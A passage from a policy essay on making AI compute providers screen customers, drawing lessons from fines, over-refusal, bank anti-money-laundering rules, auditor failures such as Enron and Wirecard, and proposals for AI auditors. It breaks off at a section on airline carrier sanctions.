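To make screening worthwhile, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed $240,000. If the regulator inspects half of all contracts, a fine just above $480,000 is enough. If it inspects one in ten, the fine has to exceed $2.4 million, and if it inspects one in a hundred, $24 million. The $100 million provider can pay any of these fines, so it will screen. But if the regulator inspects only one contract in a thousand, the fine has to exceed $240 million, and the small provider again can't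 pay. The fine therefore solves the asset problem only if the regulator has enough staff to inspect fairly often.

Fines also suit wrongs that have no obvious plaintiff. If a barred company trains a model on rented chips, the harm may be to national security, and nobody can sue the provider for a share of it. Spier and Van Loo suggest enforcement by public agencies when victims don't know someone has harmed them or can't sue.

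The main weakness is that inspectors can more easily check whether a provider followed a procedure than whether it followed it well. A provider facing only the fine will look for the cheapest screening that passes inspection, since it gains nothing by catching more. Lawmakers could add liability for the harm itself, which would give rich providers a reason to do better than the minimum while the fine held poor ones to it. This would also give providers a stronger incentive to turn away lawful customers.

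### Why gatekeepers refuse too many customers

A provider facing liability has too little reason to avoid over-refusal. When it turns away a lawful customer, it loses only its own earnings, while the customer loses the value of the computing above its price.

Suppose the contract in the example earns the provider $2 million and is worth $10 million to a lawful customer after it has paid. The provider is considering stricter screening that would catch another 5% of misuse but wrongly refuse another 10% of customers. Under strict liability, the large provider would adopt it, because it would save $250,000 in expected damages and lose only $200,000 in earnings. But counting the customers' losses, the additional mistaken refusals would cost $1.2 million, nearly five times the harm the stricter screening would prevent. The original screening still passes the test, because counting customers' losses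 raises its cost only from $240,000 to $440,000, and it saves $4 million.

Banks' excessive reporting of suspicious transactions has a similar cause. A vague negligence rule can also produce over-refusal, because a provider that is unsure what a court might later call careless will want to err on the side of caution. A fine for skipping a specified check carries less of this risk, since a provider that has done the check pays nothing if a wrongdoer gets through.

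One remedy is to reduce the damages. Spier and Van Loo propose basing them on net harm, which subtracts the benefits to other people. In their example, a bad actor's content causes 40 of harm, gives users a benefit of 15 and brings the platform 30 in revenue. The benefits total 45, so removing the content would do more harm than good. A platform that owed 40 in damages would still remove it, because it earns only 30 from it. If the platform owed 25, the harm minus the users' benefit, it would keep the content.

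The same reasoning applies to mistaken refusals. The provider receives only a sixth of the contract's $12 million value, so it counts only a sixth of the loss when it refuses a lawful customer. Setting damages at a sixth of the harm, about $830 million, would make it discount the harm by the same proportion. The large provider would still choose the original screening, which would save it about $670,000 in expected damages, but it would reject the stricter setting. However, victims of a $5 billion disaster would recover only $830 million. Victims might object to this gap between damages and compensation, though Spier and Van Loo would accept some separation between the two.

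Hua and Spier reach the opposite conclusion, that mistaken refusals can call for more liability, because of an assumption about prices. Where audits are needed, the platform in their main model charges safe firms everything that access is worth to them, so it bears the full loss when it wrongly refuses one. It therefore audits too little, to avoid losing good customers. Compute customers who can choose between several suppliers probably keep a good part of the value of access, which makes over-refusal the more likely problem. But those customers can also switch suppliers after a mistaken refusal, and then they lose much less than $10 million. The loss is greatest if every provider uses the same screening service and makes the same mistake.

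### Paying gatekeepers for good work

All these rules rely on threats. Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, argues that threats discourage gatekeepers from taking on useful work, because a gatekeeper that shows it can do a task may become liable for doing it badly. Auditors long resisted committing to look for fraud, and lawyers resisted investigating their clients' public offerings. Cunningham proposes adding rewards, partly because psychological research suggests they may promote good behaviour better than threats do.

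A reward would also avoid the asset problem, since a provider doesn't need $300 million to receive a payment. But screening catches a wrongdoer in only 0.08% of contracts, or one in 1,250, so the state would have to pay $300 million for each wrongdoer caught to cover screening that costs $240,000 per contract. This might still be a bargain if each would have caused $5 billion of harm, but it would be very hard to prove what a customer would have done, because the provider refused them before anything happened. A reward of that size would also tempt providers to accuse innocent customers.

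The state could pay for the screening, at $240,000 per contract. It would then need inspectors to confirm that providers had done the work, as it would with a fine. The choice between a subsidy and a fine is largely about whether taxpayers or the industry and its customers should pay, although providers might resist a subsidy less.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every wrongdoer the provider refuses gives up. If half of them find another supplier, screening saves $2 million instead of $4 million, and it remains worthwhile until about 94% of them switch. The provider's incentive to screen doesn't change, because under strict liability it avoids the damages whether the wrongdoer gives up or causes the harm on a competitor's machines. The example also assumes that the harm can be traced to the provider. If investigators succeed only one time in five, expected damages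 fall by four-fifths. Finally, the example treats the 80% detection rate as fixed, although wrongdoers will learn what the provider screens for.

Above all, nobody knows the probability of misuse. Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of past claims, but there is no comparable record of AI customers causing billions of dollars of harm. With the other numbers unchanged, screening is worth its cost to the provider only if the chance of misuse is above 0.006%, or about one contract in 17,000. The invented figure of one in 1,000 is well above that. At one in 100,000, screening would save $40,000 of expected harm and cost $240,000. The $5 billion figure is just as uncertain, and the expected harm saved is also proportional to it.

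This uncertainty affects some rules more than others. Under strict liability, each provider makes its own estimate, and one that believes the chance is one in 100,000 won't screen, however rich it is. Under a duty to screen, enforced by a fine, the legislature makes the estimate once for the whole industry. That prevents optimistic providers from opting out, but if the legislature is wrong, every provider will make the same mistake.

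## Banks: customer checks and suspicious activity reports

Banks have had a legal duty to screen their customers for decades, and can be fined for neglecting it. The duty is part of the law against money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money so that it can be spent openly. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, trace the American version to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it imposed customer checks that banks had long resisted. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes the detailed rules and collects the reports.

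### From opening an account to filing a report

Suppose the Singapore company opens an account at an American bank to pay for its chips. The bank has to collect the company's name, address and an official identification number before opening the account. It then has to verify them well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The bank has to check more thoroughly if the customer looks risky.

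Knowing a company's name is of little use if the company is a shell, so the bank also has to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under a 2016 FinCEN rule, these are anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. A company with five equal owners therefore has to name only the person who runs it. The bank may generally accept what the company tells it unless it knows of a reason for doubt.

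Once the account is open, the bank monitors it, typically with software that compares payments with what the bank expects of such a customer. Staff review the alerts. If a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, even if nothing looks suspicious. Criminals know the limit and split their deposits to stay below it, so since 1996 banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports, which depend on judgement. A bank must file one, normally within 30 days, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money or an attempt to evade the rules.

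The bank isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report, because a launderer who knew of it could move the money. The customer also can't sue the bank for filing it. These two rules make mistakes hard to correct. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) mentions a false report about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

Filing a suspicious activity report doesn't oblige the bank to close the account or stop the payment, so most of the regime is whistleblowing in Kraakman's sense. A bank acts as a gatekeeper mainly when it can't verify a customer's identity, when sanctions forbid it to deal with the customer, or when it decides for itself that the account isn't worth the risk.

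A bank that fails to collect a customer's details, file a required cash report or keep a suspicious activity report secret is in breach regardless of fault, although the penalty depends on whether the failure was negligent or wilful. For monitoring, the standard is closer to negligence. The law requires "reasonably designed" policies and controls, which Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Extends Deadline for Investment Advisers to Comply with AML Program* lists among the minimum requirements for all covered institutions. A bank with a sound programme isn't in breach just because a launderer evades it. But Takáts argues that the test is harsher in practice, because regulators check whether the bank reported the transactions that later turned out to be suspicious.

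### Millions of reports

American firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 280,000 in 2002, according to Judge and Kashyap. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, along with 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Casinos, money transmitters and others now file too, but banks and credit unions still submitted just over half of the suspicious activity reports in calendar year 2025, based on figures in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

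Nobody knows what share of these reports is used. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on this. FinCEN therefore can't give banks full feedback on which reports were useful, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

From 2014 to 2023, agencies accessed about 5.4% of cash transaction reports in FinCEN's search portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). That is about 9 million of the roughly 167 million filings that GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counts for the period. The percentage probably understates use, because some agencies search the data from their own systems. In fiscal year 2025, 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches FinCEN counted took place outside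 the portal.

The reports do help investigators. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, 88.6% had at least one bank or cash filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with a filing. The first figure is high partly because anyone who handles a lot of cash will have a currency transaction report, and two-thirds of the main suspects did. The second suggests that the reports are more useful for building a case against a known suspect than for finding an unknown one. However, in a GAO survey of more than 5,000 staff at six agencies, which Judge and Kashyap describe, most respondents at each agency said they had used the reports to start or assist new investigations.

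It is unclear whether more reports lead to more convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following three years. Countries with more reports had more convictions, though with diminishing returns. But the relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a trend common to all countries. The analysis could have missed a modest effect because convictions were rare (the median was about one a year for every 300,000 people), but it gives governments little reason to treat a rise in reports as a success.

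### How heavier fines can produce worse information

Takáts's model offers one explanation. A bank monitors a transfer, receives an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is laundering, and decides whether to report it. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, and use that to decide how thoroughly to investigate. The government fines the bank if investigators prove laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

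In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The signal marks 260 transfers as suspicious, of which 80 are laundering and 180 are innocent. If the bank reports only those, a reported transfer has a 31% chance of being laundering and an unreported one has a 3% chance. If investigators match their effort to those odds and establish the truth for 31% of the reported transfers and 3% of the rest, they resolve 100 transfers and catch about 25 launderers.

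If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, investigators can't tell which ones it found suspicious. They investigate 100 transfers spread evenly across the 1,000 and catch only 10 launderers, the same number they would catch if the bank had reported nothing.

The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose monitoring a transfer costs the bank $50 and filing a report costs $100. If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring. If the fine is between about $35,000 and $137,000, the bank monitors and reports only the suspicious transfers. Above $137,000, it saves money by reporting even a transfer that looks innocent. There is a 3% chance that the transfer is laundering and a 3% chance that investigators will find out, so the expected fine for not reporting is more than the $100 cost of a report.

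In Takáts's model, fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators look harder when the harm is greater, so they are more likely to find a case that a bank didn't report, and a smaller fine is enough to make banks report. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, because every unnecessary report makes the others less informative. Banks that report well would get a period free of fines.

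The American record up to 2004 fits the model. As fines rose steeply, the number of reports banks filed grew faster, by 45,000 a year in 2001–2004 compared with about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after the 2001 attacks, which could explain part of the decline.

Evidence from Italy is mixed. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to poor ones. However, Jensen and colleagues cite work by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) as evidence that Italian bankers probably report too much. Both findings could be right if the inspected banks had been reporting too little. The model also treats a report as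 only a flag, but a real report describes the transaction, which lets investigators sort the reports. Extra reports therefore probably do less damage than in the example.

### How much criminal money the system stops

The best-known estimate of the system's effect comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind this figure. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, and businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

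Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive. The total amount of criminal money is largely guesswork, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) warns readers to treat its own estimates with caution. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* puts the share of criminal profits that authorities confiscate at 1.1%, or about €1.2 billion of €110 billion, which is more than ten times Pol's figure.

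Judge and Kashyap object more fundamentally that seizures are a poor measure of success. A system that deterred every launderer would seize nothing, and a bad system could still seize large sums if enough money was being laundered. Pol's comparison of costs with recovered money also leaves out any crimes the system prevented. These objections weaken the estimate, but they don't show that the system works. Even 1.1% is very little, and a claim of strong deterrence needs separate evidence.

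The price of laundering may be a better test, since launderers should charge more if the controls make their work riskier. Takáts cites estimates that they charge 5% to 15% of the sum laundered. Nazzari and Reuter's review of the research, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, but did find that the system helps to enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, points out that official evaluations count reports and prosecutions but assume the preventive effect. Governments have hardly tried to measure this effect, which may partly explain why nobody has found a large one.

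One likely reason for the weak results is that criminals move their money elsewhere when banks are watched more closely. Judge and Kashyap recount that American lawmakers first concentrated on banks, then realised this could push criminal money towards money transmitters and similar businesses. Congress extended the duties to those businesses in 1994, but supervision of them is still much weaker.

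### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Banks sometimes avoid risk by dropping whole classes of customers, such as charities, money transmitters or banks in poor countries. The industry calls this de-risking. In a 2018 report on banks near the Mexican border, the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of these banks limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk categories because those customers drew closer regulatory attention.

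The same happens to countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Levi notes that listed countries can find it harder and more expensive to get foreign banks to process their payments. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used SWIFT payment network records and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) gives the example of South Sudan, which faces obstacles to international finance because it can't meet FATF's recommendations.

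None of this shows how many refused customers were launderers, but when a bank drops an entire country or trade, most of the customers it turns away are surely law-abiding. A law-abiding customer may lose the ability to trade and may get no useful explanation, because the bank can't tell customers about any suspicious activity report it has filed.

### TD Bank

TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering, among other charges. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the penalties were over $3 billion and that regulators capped the assets the bank can manage.

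The bank could see many signs of money laundering. According to the Justice Department, three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them moved more than $470 million, largely by depositing cash in other people's accounts, and gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards. One employee asked how this could not be money laundering, and a colleague replied that it certainly was.

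TD's failures were mostly in routine work. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated monitoring left out 92% of transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the system that handles payroll and bills. Prosecutors blamed a policy of holding the compliance budget flat while the business grew. They also said the man behind the largest money-laundering network had tried other banks and chose TD because its rules were the most permissive. Stricter banks had therefore made his work harder but had not stopped it, because he needed only one large bank with lax controls.

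The company, and so its shareholders, paid almost all of the penalty, and the money went to the government. Prosecutors had charged about two dozen people over the schemes, including two bank insiders, but no senior executive. The total penalty was more than four times the amount the networks had laundered, but it came after six years of monitoring failures, and other banks' records suggest that large fines don't change behaviour much. Global Anticorruption Blog, summarising Nazzari and Reuter, reports that regulators have fined virtually every large American and western European bank, and that the effect on share prices, if any, has been positive. The cap on TD's assets may be a stronger deterrent, because it limits the growth that the bank had put ahead of compliance.

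### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since tried to reduce paperwork. In October 2025 they told banks that a transaction close to the $10,000 limit doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report, and that banks don't have to document each decision not to file one. On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader change in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). A bank would have to establish a programme based on its risks and implement it "in all material respects". Small lapses in carrying out a sound programme would matter less, and banks could concentrate on riskier customers.

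The consultancy K2 Integrity warns that the proposal puts important guidance in its preamble, which may carry less weight with bank examiners and in enforcement than the rule itself. The accounting firm BDO still listed the change as a proposal in summer 2026.

Other American changes narrowed the system. FinCEN postponed its rule for investment advisers from 2026 to 2028. Cleary Gottlieb cites an official estimate that the rule would cover about 20,000 advisers managing $119 trillion. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from a new register of beneficial owners, which Congress had created to expose shell companies. Banks therefore still depend heavily on what these companies tell them about their owners.

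The EU has concentrated on supervision. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority started work in Frankfurt in mid-2025 and, according to the Council of the EU, has both direct and indirect supervisory powers. A common set of rules will apply from July 2027, and in 2028 the authority will begin directly supervising about 40 of the riskiest institutions. This should leave launderers fewer countries with lax supervision to choose from.

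Neither reform judges banks by how much crime they prevent. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that under the American proposal, a programme counts as effective if the bank designs it properly and carries it out. This rewards attention to serious risks over paperwork, but it still measures the bank's conduct. The Regulatory Review cites FATF's own finding that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal activity. Regulators may have no better option, since a single bank can't show how much laundering it deterred.

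### Applying the model to compute

Most proposals for compute providers copy the rules for banks. The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, for example, propose checks on customers who rent large numbers of AI chips. The checks on identity and ownership are the easiest to copy, at least for large contracts. These contracts are rare enough that an agency could read every report about them. Over-reporting would become a problem mainly if the law also covered the millions of small accounts.

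Monitoring carries over less well from banks to compute providers. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, and has a long list of crimes whose proceeds it must look out for. A firm renting out bare machines to AI developers often has neither advantage.

Banks can also use information from investigators and other financial institutions. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent financial institutions 1,065 requests from investigators about 6,883 suspects, and the institutions returned 64,259 matches. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information with each other about possible laundering. A compute provider without such a network would see only a customer's activity on its own services, and a customer could split a project among several providers much as a launderer splits deposits.

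The rule of reporting quietly and continuing to serve the customer is the hardest to apply to compute providers. A bank that keeps a suspect's account open lets investigators follow the money and sometimes recover it. In fiscal year 2025, victims and banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN recovery programme, and foreign and domestic partners froze about half of it and returned $95.5 million. If a compute provider reports the Singapore company but keeps its machines running, the company can finish training the model and copy it abroad before anyone acts on the report.

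## Auditors: gatekeepers paid by those they check

A bank seldom depends on any one depositor, but an auditor is paid by the company whose accounts it checks. A company needs an auditor's signature to sell shares to the public, so an auditor can seriously harm the company by refusing to sign, though it would probably lose the client. Until 2002 American auditors largely regulated themselves, on the theory that they had good reasons of their own to refuse.

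### Why one fee shouldn't buy a signature

Investors trust an audit firm's signature because the firm has signed honestly for many other companies. If they discover that the firm helped one client deceive them, its signature loses value for all its clients. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) sets out this theory of reputation, in which an auditor gains less from a fraud than its client does and has more to lose.

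Suppose an audit firm earns $2 billion a year from 2,000 clients that pay $1 million each, and one of them wants it to approve false accounts. If the fraud is discovered, which has a 5% chance of happening, the firm will lose a tenth of its annual income, or $200 million. The expected loss is $10 million, ten times the fee, so the firm should refuse even if no court would punish it. But if the client pays $50 million, the firm gains by signing. And if the chance of discovery is only 0.5%, the firm breaks even on a $1 million client.

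The theory therefore depends on people noticing bad audits and caring about them. Langenbucher adds that people inside a firm may see things differently from the firm as a whole, especially if they expect to leave soon. Kraakman thought large audit firms were harder to corrupt than small ones because their partners share income and liability. By that reasoning, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, should have been among the hardest to corrupt.

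### Enron

Enron was an energy trading company in Houston. Its reported revenue rose from $13.3 billion in 1996 to $100.8 billion in 2000, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. It valued its gas contracts at market prices, which left room for manipulation, and used separate partnerships to take assets and debts off its books. In 1999, for example, one of these partnerships bought a shareholding and Enron counted the sale as earnings. Enron's board let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, manage two of the partnerships despite the conflict of interest, relying on controls that failed.

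Andersen approved Enron's accounts. The In These Times article *market magics empty shell* reports that Enron paid Andersen $52 million in one year for accounting and consulting. In an interview with Multinational Monitor, Coffee gave rough figures of $27 million for auditing and $28 million for consulting, a slightly higher total split almost evenly.

Enron's board set up a committee to investigate in October 2001, and it reported the following February, two months after the company went bankrupt. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes the committee's finding that Andersen apparently "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in the audits, or its duty to tell the board about its concerns over controls on the partnerships. Andersen's managing partner, C.E. Andrews, replied that the directors were shifting blame to others. The directors had a reason to do so, since the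 board had approved Fastow's role. Morrison's *Rush to judgment* (2004) argues that people blamed Andersen before they had enough facts, and that the facts that emerged later didn't support the blame.

Andersen did not survive the Enron scandal, whatever its share of the blame. A jury convicted it in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. By then its American workforce had fallen from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Clients had begun to leave before the trial, so Andersen did lose some of its reputation, but the prosecution makes it impossible to tell how much damage that loss alone would have done.

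Andersen had so much to lose that it should have refused to sign off on Enron's accounts, especially since Enron's $52 million was only about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. But the partner in charge of a client that size may owe most of his income and standing to it. He has much more to lose from a quarrel with the client than the firm does, and he bears only a small part of the loss if the firm's reputation suffers.

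### Coffee's explanation

Enron was one of several large American accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002. To explain them, Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, looks at what gatekeepers stood to gain or lose. During the 1990s, the expected cost of going along with managers' misbehaviour fell and the expected benefit rose. Companies then manipulated their earnings more and had to correct published accounts more often. Many commentators blamed greed or a decline in business morals, but Coffee (2004), in *What Caused Enron?*, objects that nobody can reliably measure such a decline, and that inferring it from the number of scandals assumes what has to be proved.

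The cost fell partly because the law changed. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits against people who had merely aided a securities fraud. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue and limited most defendants' liability to their own share of the fault.

The benefit rose because audit firms were selling more consulting to the companies they audited. Coffee told Multinational Monitor that a watchdog won't be very effective "if the person you are supposed to watch feeds you". Consulting also gave managers a quiet way to punish a strict auditor. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, which makes investors suspicious, but it can cancel a consulting project without telling anyone.

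Coffee's remaining explanation is the stock market boom. Investors who are making money every month have little reason to ask how carefully an auditor checked the accounts, so a good reputation earns the auditor less. Langenbucher draws on this work to argue that a reputation's value is volatile during market euphoria.

These changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Coffee also said that Andersen was not very different from the other four large firms. If so, Andersen's incentives help explain why scandals became more common, but not why the worst one happened at Enron, which Coffee called "maddeningly idiosyncratic".

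### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies, and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also gave control over the auditor to the audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, so an auditor who suspects the chief financial officer no longer answers to that officer. But the company still pays the fee, and Langenbucher notes that the Act did not fundamentally change auditors' liability.

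The Act's effect is hard to measure because it applied to nearly every listed company at once, leaving few similar companies for comparison, and because investors had also become warier after the crash. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The accounts in those cases may still have been correct, and inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, but the figures are high for a system more than twenty years old. Without outside inspections, investors would probably never have heard of most of these failures, so the failures could not have damaged the firms' reputations.

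### Wirecard

Europe adopted similar reforms in a 2014 EU regulation, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to listed clients, required companies to change auditors periodically, and relied on national bodies to supervise audit firms. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 while those rules were in force. Its books showed €1.9 billion in trustee accounts in Asia, but the money probably never existed. EY, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

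Press reports at the time said EY had relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether it held the money. Limits on consulting do little to stop an auditor from accepting the wrong evidence. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days of EY's refusal to sign the 2019 accounts, but the refusal came years too late for most investors.

In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. Germany had already raised the cap on what an auditor can owe the company that hired it, and removed the cap for gross negligence. But Langenbucher points out that the new law gave investors no right of their own to sue. Investors also can't recover from Germany's financial regulator for its ban on betting against Wirecard's shares, because the EU's highest court held that the relevant EU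 rules gave them no right to do so.

Courts have long worried about letting everyone who relied on a company's accounts sue its auditors. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A compute provider could raise a similar objection if it had to compensate everyone harmed by a model trained on its chips.

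### When several gatekeepers share a deal

A company selling shares usually hires accountants, lawyers and an investment bank, any of which might stop a fraud, but each may leave the work to the others. Suppose there are three firms, and each would detect 60% of frauds if it looked carefully. Two careful firms would together catch 84%. A careful check by the third would raise this to only about 94%, but would cost as much as if that firm were working alone.

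The opposite problem arises when no firm can see enough by itself to detect fraud. The lawyers may have read an unusual side agreement and the accountants may have seen a matching payment, but neither looks suspicious without the other. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch argues that earlier scholars assumed either a single gatekeeper or several that could each prevent fraud alone. In practice gatekeepers depend on one another, and dividing the work leaves gaps. Tuch compares gatekeepers to people who jointly cause an injury, and proposes rules to make them cooperate.

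On the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Tuch applies this to the proposal to give gatekeepers immunity if they report their suspicions early. Gatekeepers may have no suspicions to report until they pool what they know, so Tuch would also encourage them to share information. The immunity is hard to design. If it is narrow, a bank that reports a client may increase its own liability, because the report shows that the bank knew of warning signs and therefore had to investigate more thoroughly. Broad immunity would let the bank file a report and stop checking.

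The same gaps could appear in computing, where a data-centre owner, a reseller and the customer's bank each hold part of the record. If each had a duty to check only its own part, all three could miss wrongdoing that would be visible in their combined records.

### Advisers who are seldom sued

Companies also pay law firms, accountants and consultants to help them obey the law. These advisers design reporting systems and investigate suspected misconduct, and prosecutors and courts often treat a company more leniently for having hired them. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Shapira and Eckstein, 2024) finds that the advisers almost always escape consequences when compliance fails, even after enormous scandals.

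In the United States, shareholders who want to sue an adviser generally have to show early in the case that it acted in bad faith. That requires internal documents, which shareholders usually can't obtain. The company's managers have the documents but are reluctant to sue, partly because the adviser could reveal embarrassing facts about them in court.

The market doesn't correct this either. Shareholders would like an adviser to find misconduct, but managers choose the adviser. Managers whose pay depends on the current share price may not want anyone to stop a profitable violation or trace the blame to them. Shapira and Eckstein argue that managers use shareholders' money to buy "plausible deniability", while advisers keep a growing source of income by not being too strict. An adviser in this market can profit from a reputation for leniency, the reverse of what reputation theory predicts.

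Shapira and Eckstein argue that prosecutors should give companies credit for hiring outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be open about their work. They also want shareholders to have better access to the documents. A compute law with a safe harbour for providers that hire an outside screening firm would need a similar condition, because providers would otherwise have good reason to choose a firm that rarely finds anything.

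### Langenbucher's plan for AI gatekeepers

Langenbucher applies the lessons of auditing to firms that check whether AI systems comply with the law. These include established audit and law firms, specialised start-ups, and publicly accredited organisations such as the "notified bodies" that can certify AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Start-ups have little reputation to lose and may try to win business by certifying leniently. Established firms have reputations to protect, but may also sell consulting to the clients they check.

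Langenbucher borrows the audit committee from audit law, along with the requirement that gatekeepers be independent of their clients. Auditors and finance directors share an accounting vocabulary, but lawyers and programmers may not agree on what "fairness" or "explainability" means. Langenbucher therefore suggests that companies set up AI committees, or appoint directors who can explain the technical findings to the rest of the board. People who are both independent and knowledgeable enough may be hard to find.

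The plan adds accreditation modelled on the rules for notified bodies, which must employ competent staff and may not do consultancy that compromises their independence. New York City, by contrast, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools but doesn't require auditors to hold a licence. Langenbucher would also have gatekeepers publish their general testing methods but give each client only a short certificate or score. Outsiders could then judge the test without seeing the client's trade secrets. Langenbucher accepts that gatekeepers might lose a competitive advantage by publishing their methods, and that the industry might settle on poor methods too early.

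Langenbucher rejects strict liability because AI law is still vague, which would make insurance expensive and encourage gatekeepers to demand unnecessary precautions. A gatekeeper hired to test for bias may also see too little of a system to be the party that can prevent other harms at the lowest cost.

Ordinary liability can be unpredictable too. The French company PIP made breast implants from industrial silicone, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its procedures. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, and left liability to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts held it liable for the same conduct. The EU later made unannounced inspections compulsory, which gave certifiers clearer guidance than either set of judgments.

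The plan's main weakness is that companies can often avoid these gatekeepers. The AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so a certifier's refusal may stop very little. A customer that needs thousands of chips can't as easily supply its own. But independence is harder to arrange for a compute provider. Lawmakers could stop auditors from selling consulting because auditing is a separate business, whereas a provider makes its money by renting chips to the customers it would have to refuse.

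### How much of the income is at stake

The record of auditors suggests checking what share of any gatekeeper's income comes from the client it must refuse. The Singapore company's $26 million contract would be about a quarter of annual revenue for a specialised AI cloud with revenue of $100 million, but less than 0.03% for a general cloud with revenue of $100 billion. The larger provider can much better afford to refuse, unless it also owns part of the customer, as some cloud firms do with AI developers.

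Andersen's experience suggests asking the same question about whoever makes the decision. A salesperson at the large cloud might earn most of a year's bonus from that one contract. A provider could reduce the risk by giving the decision to staff whose pay doesn't depend on sales. A regulator could check this arrangement more easily than it could judge whether each refusal was right. Moving the decision would not help at the small cloud, where everybody's job might depend on keeping the customer.

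## Airlines and hauliers: fines for passengers without papers

Airlines, like auditors, are paid by the people they check, but no single passenger matters to an airline as much as Enron did to Arthur Andersen's partners. An airline can turn almost anyone away without losing much money, and governments give it a reason to do so through rules known as carrier sanctions. Under these rules, an airline or shipping line pays a fine for each person it brings to a border without valid travel documents, and it may also have to pay for the person's return. The UK has a separate scheme for lorries that arrive with people hidden inside.

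### What carriers owe

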